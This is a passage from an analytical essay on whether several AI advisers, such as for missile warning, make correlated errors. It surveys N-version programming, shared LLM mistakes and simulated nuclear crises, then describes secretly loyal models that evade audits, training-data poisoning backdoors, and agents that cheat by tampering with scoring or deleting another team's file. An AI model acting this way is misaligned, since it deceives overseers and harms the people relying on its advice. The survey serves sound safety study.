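Twenty-seven programs for one problem are too few to show whether the launch program was unusual. Van der Meulen (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, drew on more than 2.5 million entries to an online programming contest, supplied by Miguel Revilla and covering over 1,500 problems. For each problem he studied, he ran the entries on thousands of inputs and calculated how often two randomly chosen programs would fail together.

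Unreliable programs failed almost independently. For reliable ones, adding a second program reduced undetected failures about a hundredfold on average. This is a large gain, but independent failures would give a ten-thousandfold reduction for programs that each fail on one input in 10,000. Debugging probably explains the difference. Careless slips vary from person to person and are easy to find, so the errors that remain are mostly ones that many people make.

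Bishop's review contains similar evidence from a reactor-protection experiment. Only 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification, which every team shared. Testing removed most of the others, and 10 of the 18 faults that remained came from the specification. If AI advisers go through the same exercises before a government accepts them, the exercises may likewise remove the errors that a second adviser would have caught and leave the ones both advisers share.

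Contest entries are short programs by anonymous volunteers, so the hundredfold figure may not apply to large systems. Commercial products offer a more realistic test, though a less precise one. Van der Meulen describes Gashi's study of bug reports from four database products. Very few bugs affected more than one product, and none caused failures in more than two. That is encouraging for products from different companies, but bug reports leave out failures that nobody noticed.

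### When language models write the versions

Language models have removed the main practical obstacle to N-version programming, the cost of paying several teams. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment by giving the original specification to coding agents, which are language models that can write, run and correct programs. Combining 23 models with three programming languages produced 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the 200-case entry test.

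Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed in a million tests, and the other 21 failed at least once. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, while about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. The 21 programs that failed form 210 pairs, and in 121 of these pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. In many of those 121 pairs, the two programs came from different companies' tools or used different programming languages.

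The main cause was a geometry mistake. To test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three. A smaller circle can sometimes contain them, and in those cases the test could give the wrong answer. Some programs also made an error with angles similar to the students' cosine fault, using a form of the comparison that is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with the required rounding.

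Ron and colleagues also tried every possible trio of programs. Majority voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. They present this as strong evidence for N-version programming, but it is weaker than it looks because most of the gain came from outvoting one bad program. That program failed 10,469 times, and without it the average for single programs would have been about 173. Voting does protect well against an outlier, and the worst trio failed only 419 times. But it could not correct the shared geometry mistake when two of the three programs contained it.

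Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 language models on a wider range of problems, using 224 contest-style tasks, five programming languages and three ways of wording the request. After programs that failed basic checks were discarded, the average program solved its task completely 88% of the time. A vote among three programs raised this to 90%, and a vote among five to 91%. These gains were less than half of what would have been possible if the programs had failed independently.

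The makeup of the group mattered more than its size. Three programs from one model achieved 27% of the possible improvement, while trios that included different models achieved 44%. Rewording the request made almost no difference, even when the researchers asked for an unconventional solution. So asking one model the same question in several ways is a poor substitute for asking another model. Failures also overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a task allowed.

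Counting different failure patterns can exaggerate diversity. On one task, 34 partly correct programs showed 16 patterns of failure, but most of the failures had the same cause. The programs relied on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the grid's contents were arranged. Similarly, two advisers could disagree in many exercises and still share an assumption that misleads both in a crisis.

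The best single model was right 98% of the time, compared with 97% for the best pair. A government should therefore compare any proposed panel with its best member, not its average one. Companies have since released stronger models than those in either experiment, so the individual error rates are probably out of date. Among the models that Nogueira and colleagues tested, the stronger ones' failures overlapped less with those of other models, but were still not independent.

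### From programs to advisers

A program's specification defines what counts as a correct answer. The equivalent for an AI adviser is its instructions, including what it should treat as an attack. If a command gives the same instructions to advisers from two different companies, and those instructions don't explain how to treat an unannounced research rocket, both advisers may make the same mistake. Separate teams could write each adviser's instructions, but Bishop warns that two specifications may not mean the same thing. The advisers would then sometimes disagree because they were answering different questions.

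People and language models writing the launch program forty years apart made mistakes on the same kinds of geometry. Ambiguous satellite images would probably produce a similar overlap in advisers' mistakes, so tests of a pair of advisers should include many such images.

Conventional programs, unlike AI advisers, fail on the same inputs each time they run. Paul Ammann and Knight mapped some of the inputs that made the 1986 programs fail, in a paper included in Knight's *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (1987). These inputs formed solid regions, inside which the program was wrong every time. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so testing two advisers once on a case can't show whether they will fail on it together. Testers have to repeat the case many times, and start again when a company updates its model.

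Ammann and Knight also tried moving each radar point slightly and running the same program again. This easily avoided some faults, because a small shift moved the data out of the region where the program failed, but it worked poorly for others. Operators could try the same with an AI adviser by varying its radar data within the sensor's margin of error. If the verdict changes, they have reason to distrust it, but they learn little if it stays the same, because the data may lie deep inside a region where the adviser is always wrong.

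These experiments used random inputs, not ones chosen to make the programs fail. An attacker who knew about the geometry mistake could pick one of the 419 inputs that defeated the worst trio in Ron and colleagues' experiment.

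## Do language models from different makers make the same mistakes?

The coding agents that repeated the 1986 experiment came from several companies, yet many of their programs failed on exactly the same inputs. An AI adviser would mostly judge evidence rather than write programs, so a closer test is to give language models from different makers the same questions, with known answers, and compare their mistakes.

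### How often two models choose the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. They used existing answers from two public leaderboards, one covering 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the other, run by Stanford, covering 71 models and 14,042 questions. On the first leaderboard, pairs of models chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on average, compared with the 13% expected if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On Stanford's, the average was 60%, compared with 33% by chance.

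Two models can easily make the same mistakes more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Two strangers would often choose the same one. This is still a problem for a leader with two advisers, because a tempting wrong answer can mislead both of them even if they have nothing else in common.

Some pairs of models made nearly identical mistakes. A Google model and one from the company Writer both missed about 22% of Stanford's questions, and on 99.9% of those they chose the same wrong option. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were related, so a government that bought both would think it had two independent advisers.

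More accurate models shared more of their mistakes. On Stanford's leaderboard, agreement on wrong answers was about 2 percentage points higher when two models had the same maker, and about 13 points higher when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the other leaderboard, the increases were about 7 points for a shared maker and 5 for accuracy. Faulty answer keys may explain part of this. If the key is wrong, accurate models will tend to agree on the right answer, which will be scored as a shared mistake.

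Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. If they actually do so on 91%, that is halfway from 82% to 100%, so the simplest version of the measure is 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gave each option.

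In another test, nine models graded the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The graders gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after scores were adjusted for those models' accuracy. A large Qwen model, made by Alibaba, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a more accurate Llama model's. So asking a second adviser to review the first one's assessment doesn't solve the problem of shared errors, because the reviewer will tend to approve mistakes it would have made itself.

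Language models from different makers can make the same mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on ten of the 15 questions they both missed, when about five matches would be expected from the options each model tended to pick. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched on ten of the 14 they both missed. With Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model, it was six of 12, which could be chance. When asked repeatedly, the models gave the same wrong answer to these questions roughly four times out of five, so asking each adviser the same question many times would often fail to expose a shared mistake.

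About a dozen questions per pair is very little data, and Ding warns that the answer keys for a few of them may be wrong. There is much more data on confidence within a single model. When GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of 50 attempts, that answer was wrong 48% of the time.

### How many opinions a panel is worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put nine models from seven makers on a panel. Each read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled every pair, and Kohli took their most common answer as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

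effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

Two judges like these are worth 1.4 independent votes, and nine are worth 2.2. As the panel grows, the number approaches 1 divided by the correlation, so even a hundred judges would be worth no more than about 2.6 votes.

The nine models were unanimous on 319 pairs of sentences and wrong on 29 of those, or 9.1%. If their errors had been independent, models of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02% of their unanimous answers. Unanimous answers were still more reliable than those of the best single model, which was wrong on 28% of the whole set, but a leader who treated them as nearly certain would have greatly underestimated the risk of error.

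Some of the "errors" are debatable, because people often disagreed about the right label. Kohli repeated the calculation on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people had agreed, and the panel was still worth only 2.7 independent votes. Differences in human disagreement explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent votes would have achieved. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, these pairs may have been hard for models without being hard for people. Officers who choose test cases that they find confusing could easily miss the ones that mislead every adviser.

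Rewording the question or reversing the order of the labels did not change the result. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation slightly, to 0.46, and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72% to 69%. Kohli estimates that panels of people are worth four to six votes, but this comparison favours people because their answers also define which answers are correct, and because Kohli simulated each panel by drawing fresh labels from the pool for every question, which hides any one person's consistent biases.

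Other tasks give similar results. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different small models when estimating quantities. At that correlation, 30 models would be worth about 1.7 independent estimates. Removing the 5.5% of the answer key that an audit flagged as possibly wrong made little difference. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84% of questions, while the best single model was right on 91%. At least one model was right on 98% of questions, but the vote could not identify which one.

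These scores are a poor argument against requiring corroboration, because a weaker adviser can make a vote less accurate, but under a rule that requires both advisers to agree, it can only block a recommendation. The scores do show that agreement is worth much less than you would expect from the number of advisers.

### What a second company adds

If models shared mistakes mainly because they had the same maker, buying from two companies would remove most of the shared mistakes. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families, as did Kohli and, separately, Gorbett and colleagues. The table gives the average error correlations from these studies.

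| Study | Task | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Relation between two sentences | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen | Mixed questions, mostly easy | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen | Hard multiple-choice questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | True or false claims, first method | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | True or false claims, second method | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Switching makers lowered the correlation between models' errors every time, but only by 0.02 to 0.10. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs were all models from different companies, and Claude and Google's Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Asking a model from a second maker is still much better than asking the same model again. In one of Chen's tests, repeated answers from the best model had an error correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 for different models of similar accuracy.

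Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For this comparison, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect whether each model treated a claim as true, using its internal activity rather than its written answers. The table's two methods are different ways of training these probes. With the first, pairing models across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced false agreement only from 9.8% of false claims to 8.9%. With the second, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

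Part of the reason is that two families contained only one model each. Those models were less accurate than average and could appear only in cross-family pairs, so they made those pairs look worse. Without these two models, false agreement still fell by only about one point with the first method and did not change with the second. When Gorbett and colleagues compared only models of similar size, the drop in correlation was no longer clear either.

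The more important reason is the models' high error rates. The probes were wrong on roughly a fifth of the claims, so two of them would often be wrong together by chance, which accounted for about half of the false agreement. Chance matters less when advisers are accurate. If each raises a false alarm in 1% of quiet cases, the formula for false agreement gives 0.37% at a correlation of 0.36 and 0.27% at 0.26, a reduction of more than a quarter. A model from a second company could therefore help a warning centre more than Gorbett and colleagues' results suggest. This assumes that the correlation falls by as much when errors are rare, which nobody has tested.

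Their results also ranged from 0.5% to 29% false agreement, depending on the pair. Testing two models together is much more informative than knowing who made them. Choosing models for their measured diversity has not worked well so far. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared 200 groups chosen that way with groups of similar ability. The groups chosen for diversity gave the same wrong answer slightly less often, but the difference was so small that it could be due to chance.

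### Questions that defeat every model

Chen focuses on questions that every model on a panel gets wrong. If these make up 5% of all questions, no method of picking one of the models' answers, including voting, can be right more than 95% of the time. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of language models predicted that all would fail on only 2.1%.

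Pairwise correlations don't show how often all the advisers err together, which is also why r alone could not settle the false-alarm rate under two-of-three voting. This limitation begins with the third adviser and grows as more are added, so a government that uses three or more would have to count their joint failures directly. However, seventeen problems are not many, and a few faulty answer keys would inflate the count.

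The form of the question also made a large difference. Chen asked models 79 graduate-level science questions, once with multiple-choice options and once without. With options, each question was answered correctly by at least one model. Without them, every model was wrong on ten questions (12.7%), and average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%.

Chen's count may make open questions look worse for a corroboration requirement than they are, because it includes every question that all the models got wrong, even when their wrong answers differed. Advisers that give different wrong answers don't corroborate each other. Nobody has yet measured whether asking open questions reduces false agreement by more than it increases error.

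### When forecasts share an outcome

The highest correlation between the errors of leading companies' models comes from a forecasting study. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of each of 568 events on which the forecasting website Metaculus already had an answer. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

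That conclusion depends on Spiro's definition of an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Both models' errors on a question therefore subtract the same outcome. If one forecaster always answers 30% and another always answers 60%, both errors are negative when the event happens and positive when it doesn't. Their correlation is exactly 1, even though neither forecaster considered the question.

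A more realistic example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that half of the events happen. Two models give an average forecast of 70% for those that do and 40% for those that don't. Around these averages, each model's forecasts vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, and one model's variations have nothing to do with the other's. The average error is then −0.3 when the event happens and +0.4 when it does not. This swing of 0.7 contributes 0.7² × ¼, or 0.1225, to the variance of each model's errors, and the model's own variation contributes 0.04. The correlation is the shared part divided by the total:

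0.1225 / (0.1225 + 0.04) ≈ 0.75

These imaginary models would have a mean squared error of 0.165, within the range of 0.161 to 0.183 for Spiro's three models. So the outcome alone could produce nearly all of the 0.77 correlation. Whether it did depends on how the real forecasts were spread, and Spiro could check by calculating the correlation separately for events that happened and events that did not. Spiro also cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but the comparison is fair only if the earlier research defined errors the same way.

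The résumé test in Kim and colleagues' study has a similar weakness. Twenty models rated how well applicants fitted jobs. The researchers subtracted the same human rating from every model's score, then found a correlation of about 0.65 between the models' results. The formula for false agreement avoids this problem because it covers only quiet cases, in which the outcome is always the same.

Apart from the correlation, Spiro found that all three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) describes a shared lean in trading advice among models that had no contact with one another. If models for missile warning shared a lean towards "yes, this is an attack", a second model would do little to correct it.

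### Advice in simulated crises

A leader may also ask an adviser what to do, and experts often disagree about the right answer. When they disagree, researchers can't count errors, but they can compare how far different models escalate.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, including one for each model against itself. On every turn, both sides simultaneously chose one of 30 moves, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows the share of games in which each model reached a given level.

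| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column is misleading. To represent technical failures or unauthorised acts, Payne's rules sometimes replaced a model's move with a more violent one. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical post on an online forum, points out that these accidents could only escalate. Each nuclear-level move had a 5–15% chance of jumping one to three steps up the ladder, and this happened 46 times in the 21 games. Accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. Payne reports this too, but still cites those games as evidence that GPT-5.2 was "willing" to go that far. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. According to the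 post, Payne's totals for lower levels of violence also include moves that accidents had escalated.

The criticism doesn't affect the clearest similarity between the models, which is that none of the three ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing. The accident rule can't explain this because it applied only to nuclear-level moves. The game itself might explain it, since aggression tended to win, as the post also notes. Three advisers that all refuse to concede may be responding to the same description of the situation, and a real command could also describe a crisis to all its advisers in the same words.

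The models differed just as markedly. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Claude escalated to about the same level in both. But no scenario was run both with and without a deadline, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effects of other differences between the scenarios.

Forecasting an opponent's next move was one task in the games that had a right answer. On a scale where all-out war counts as 1,000, GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents by 43 points on average, Gemini overestimated them by 55, and Claude was close to accurate. The models faced different opponents, so these averages don't measure error correlation, but they don't suggest a common bias. The worst errors were more alike. In separate games with deadlines, Claude and Gemini both took GPT-5.2's unfulfilled threats as a sign of restraint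 and failed to foresee how far it would escalate.

In a different test, models from several companies gave almost the same advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) put models in three scenarios, where their side was desperate, evenly matched or dominant, and ran each scenario 30 times in each of four languages. GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched nuclear weapons in 83–100% of runs under every condition. These models come from companies in the United States, France and China, so their agreement could look like broad support for a launch.

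Anthropic's models differed widely in how often they launched. In the evenly matched scenario in English, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched, Haiku 4.5 launched in 33% of runs, and Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93%. Sonnet's rate fell to 17% in Japanese. A panel of models from one company would have disagreed more than a panel from four companies. GPT-5.2 launched almost every time here but was very restrained in Payne's games without deadlines, which suggests that the setting can matter as much as the maker.

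Older comparisons also found both differences and similarities between models. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2 72B recommended escalation significantly more often than the other models tested. But the models often had similar country biases, giving more restrained recommendations for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), Solopova, Skorik and colleagues ran six models through four simulations of real crises. The models chose much as people did at first, and their choices diverged over later rounds, but all six justified their choices in similar language about stability and cooperation. An officer who compared only the explanations might have thought that the models agreed.

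Models from rival companies can agree on a launch because of how someone described the scenario, which supports leaving their recommendations out of the count. These findings don't show how often models would falsely agree that an attack is under way.

### Models that differ in conduct

Models differ far more in how often they cheat than in most of these comparisons. The safety-testing company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring system or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using.

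Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Models with broadly similar designs can therefore behave differently. These differences in cheating matter because an adviser might misreport in order to complete a task, and they are a good reason to reject some models altogether.

Two models that cheat at different rates can still cheat in many of the same cases. If Flash cheated in every case where Astra did, the correlation would be only about 0.07, because Flash also cheated in so many cases where Astra did not. Yet Flash would never have exposed any of Astra's cheating. Someone would have to publish the results case by case to show whether one model could catch another's misconduct.

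### Why the mistakes overlap

Researchers have shown some causes of overlap in models' mistakes by changing one thing and measuring again. Chen removed the answer options, and Kohli asked for step-by-step reasoning. When Ding reordered the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, although the sample was too small to be sure of the drop. The model also chose option D too rarely, whatever D contained. If other makers' models share this bias, they will sometimes agree for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

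The evidence for other causes is only correlational. In Kim and colleagues' data, models shared more mistakes if they had the same maker, the same underlying architecture or similar size, or if they were more accurate. Together, these features explained between a third and three-fifths of the variation between pairs. The more reliable programs in van der Meulen's contest data also shared more of their failures, but we can only guess whether language models do so for the same reason.

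The most popular explanations for shared mistakes have been tested the least. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that coming from different companies is weak evidence that models are independent, because companies train on overlapping public data, test against the same benchmarks, and build on common base models or on each other's outputs. Training one model on another's outputs, called distillation, could pass mistakes directly from one company's model to another's. Distillation, an undisclosed licence or a common base model might explain a pair like the Google and Writer models. Spiro adds that models may converge because companies all train them on human feedback, and says that separating these causes was beyond the study.

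Models may also have picked up people's errors. Before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters on Metaculus tended to be wrong on the same topics as Spiro's models, with a correlation of 0.87, but that figure is based on only five topics. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) suggests, as a hypothesis for future experiments, that models escalate because scholars of international relations have written more about how wars grow than about how they stop.

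To learn how data and training method each affect shared errors, researchers would need to train pairs of models that differ in only one of the two and compare their mistakes. None of these studies did so, and it would be expensive at the scale of a leading model. Until then, a government can't use what makers disclose to calculate how independent two AI advisers are, so it has to measure how often they make the same mistakes.

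### No measurements on warning data

No public study measures how strongly AI advisers' errors correlate on real missile-warning data. The studies cited here tested models on text, and most of those models were wrong far more often than any warning centre would tolerate. Newer models now outperform nearly all of them. The results show that assuming independent errors is a bad default, but they aren't enough to determine the correlation, r, for a particular pair of advisers.

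Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check that works even when nobody knows the right answer. An officer could ask each adviser whether "an attack is under way" is true and, separately, whether "no attack is under way" is true. One of the statements must be false, so if both advisers accept both statements, they must have shared an error. On three sets of ordinary text, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false, and this check alone could prove that at least 2–11% were. The check can't detect a shared error when both advisers accept the false statement and reject the true one, which is the more dangerous case.

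A warning centre could do much better with its own archives. NORAD held 3,850 missile display conferences in 1979 and early 1980. Suppose a centre ran two advisers on the sensor data from that many past events, none of them a real attack, and each adviser raised a false alarm in 1% of them. If their errors were independent, the expected number of events on which both raised a false alarm would be 0.4, so there would probably be none. At a correlation of 0.3, there would be about 12. An archive of that size could therefore tell the two situations apart, but only for the kinds of false alarm that had already happened.

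## Can one attacker mislead several advisers at once?

Two advisers make some of the same mistakes by accident, and an attacker would try to add more. How well that works depends mainly on what the attacker tampers with. A spy inside one AI company can alter only that company's models, but someone who fakes a photograph can mislead every adviser that examines it.

| Where the tampering enters | Who could do it | Which advisers it reaches |
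|---|---|---|
| One developer's staff or training process | An insider, a foreign intelligence service, the company's own leaders | That developer's models |
| Public training data | Anyone who can publish on the web | Models whose developers collected the material and did not filter it out |
| A model or dataset that several developers reuse | Whoever made or altered it | Models built on it, to varying degrees |
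| Reports and images during the crisis | An enemy who can fake or stage evidence | Every adviser that reads them |

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, from subversion, which makes it act in the attacker's interest. Sabotage is fairly easy to notice because ordinary performance tests reveal it. Subversion is the greater danger for a warning centre because the model can perform well until the attacker needs it to mislead.

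### A compromise inside one company

*A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines a model as secretly loyal if someone has deliberately made it advance a particular actor's interests without telling the people who use or inspect it. The possible beneficiaries it lists include foreign states, corporations and AI company executives. A year earlier, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warned in *AI-Enabled Coups* that such loyalties could be hard to detect.

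Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built simple examples of models with a secret loyalty. They trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen model to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one particular politician, but only when the user already held extreme views of a particular kind. The models did this in about 70% of conversations that met the condition, at most 2.5% of those that didn't, and at most 1% of those about a different politician.

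The two researchers then tried to detect the loyalty by questioning the models. Five standard techniques found nothing when the auditor knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty, or when the auditor also knew what would trigger it. When the auditor instead knew which politician the model favoured, no technique succeeded in more than 17% of attempts. Inspecting the training data worked much better. An AI monitor picked out poisoned conversations even when they were only about 3% of the data, although it also flagged more harmless ones. But a government that buys a finished model may never see its training data.

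Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *AuditBench*, using 56 models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as loyalty to a particular country. An AI investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts through ordinary conversation and in 58% with the best additional tool. The test made the investigator's task easier than a real audit, because it was told that each model had a hidden behaviour and was allowed ten guesses. The best tools helped little with the models that had learned their behaviour from examples and had the strongest training against confessing it. However, the investigator was a small Claude model, and a stronger one would probably find more.

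A second adviser is most useful when one model has a hidden loyalty. If one company's model raises a false alarm to benefit a foreign state, a model from another company will probably still report what the evidence shows, and a corroboration requirement would then stop decision-makers from acting on the alarm. Unlike an auditor, the second model doesn't have to discover the loyalty, only be free of it, so nobody needs to know in advance that the first model was compromised, or how.

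*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on an online forum, makes this case in more detail. It argues that a secret loyalty exists only if a specific actor planted it, and that one actor is unlikely to get into every leading company. It therefore recommends that governments buy models from several companies and have the models check each other's work. The few known examples of models favouring particular people or companies are consistent with this argument, since there is no obvious reason for a rival company's model to share the same bias. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, in July 2025 xAI's Grok 4 was consulting Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions, behaviour that xAI described as unintended. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, report that some AI systems play down their own creators' controversies.

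But the same essay expects several states to have secret access to the leading AI companies by the time AI can automate AI research. A state that can place an agent in one company may well be able to place an agent in another. Suppose a hostile state has a 10% chance of corrupting any one company's model. If its chances at two companies are independent, it will corrupt both 1% of the time. But suppose the 10% reflects uncertainty about the state's abilities, with an even chance that it can't corrupt any model and an even chance that it has an independent 20% chance at each company. It will then corrupt both 2% of the time. This is Eckhardt and Lee's equation with the attacker's skill in place of the input's difficulty. Consulting a second company still reduces the risk substantially, from 10% to 2%, but full independence would reduce it to 1%.

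The essay's outlook is less optimistic for models that develop aims of their own. If it's very hard to train a model to have the right aims, every company may fail, and for the same reasons. According to the essay, it's also more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead of the rest, which would leave no comparable model to use as a check.

### Documents planted on the public web

People outside an AI developer can also influence what its models learn. Banerjee and Aarne describe a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who had no access to DeepSeek, placed text in public code repositories. DeepSeek later trained its R1 model on that text, which let users bypass the model's safeguards.

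*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that poisoning a large model took about as many malicious documents as poisoning a small one. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents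 made up 0.00016% of the training data.

If the number of documents an attacker needs barely depends on the size of the model or its dataset, one set of documents could affect several companies' models at once. The companies would only have to collect the same pages and fail to filter them out. Buying a second adviser from a different company would then not remove the fault, and a report containing the trigger phrase could activate it in both advisers.

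Companies mostly keep their training data secret, but public datasets suggest the overlap could be large. Almost all the documents in Dolma 3, a large public training dataset, come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as do all the documents in two other widely used datasets. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) used simulated comments to examine whether comments on ordinary websites could end up in training data. They estimated that current collection and filtering would let planted text through on about 0.13% of web pages, which is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. Developers who start from Common Crawl and use similar filters would tend to keep the same planted text.

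Several findings make the threat look less severe. Anthropic stresses in its summary of the 250-document study that the planted behaviours were simple and low-stakes. The largest model tested was also far smaller than today's leading ones, and *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that sensitivity to poisoning depends on model size and on how far training has progressed, so the number of documents needed may not be constant everywhere. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. Graf and colleagues planted preferences between rival brands, such as Boeing and Airbus, then trained the models to act as assistants. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%.

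According to *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), other studies have seen planted behaviour survive later training, but they looked only at what chatbots wrote, not at what AI agents did. Those studies are still relevant to a warning centre, because a false report of an attack would be written output.

A model that produces gibberish can't falsely confirm an attack. But if the same phrase made both advisers produce gibberish, neither could support a true warning, and the corroboration requirement would block it, though officers would see that something had gone wrong. Planting a believable false assessment that appears only in the right circumstances is much harder, and none of these studies did it.

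### Models and datasets that several developers reuse

Developers often build on other people's models or train on text that other models wrote. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered that training on such text can pass on traits that nobody can see in it. In the standard experiment, as described in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls, have it continue lists of numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything but numbers. They then train a "student" model on the numbers, and the student often comes to favour owls as well. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning, and concluded that with number lists it required the teacher and student to share a base model, the starting point from which developers train different versions.

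Later experiments mostly support that limit. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that none of the three animal preferences it tested transferred between Qwen and OLMo, an openly published model, in either direction. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some transfer between different base models, but it was much weaker. When teacher and student were the same small Pythia model, 97% of the students showed a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, with a median rise of 35 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, only 14% did, and the median rise among those was 2.5 points.

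The effect also depends heavily on how a developer trains the student model. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests, a student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time after training that adjusted the whole model, and 87% after training that adjusted only a very small add-on. Developers commonly use such add-ons because they cost less. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the whole effect to the add-on method, but Tang and colleagues produced the effect without an add-on.

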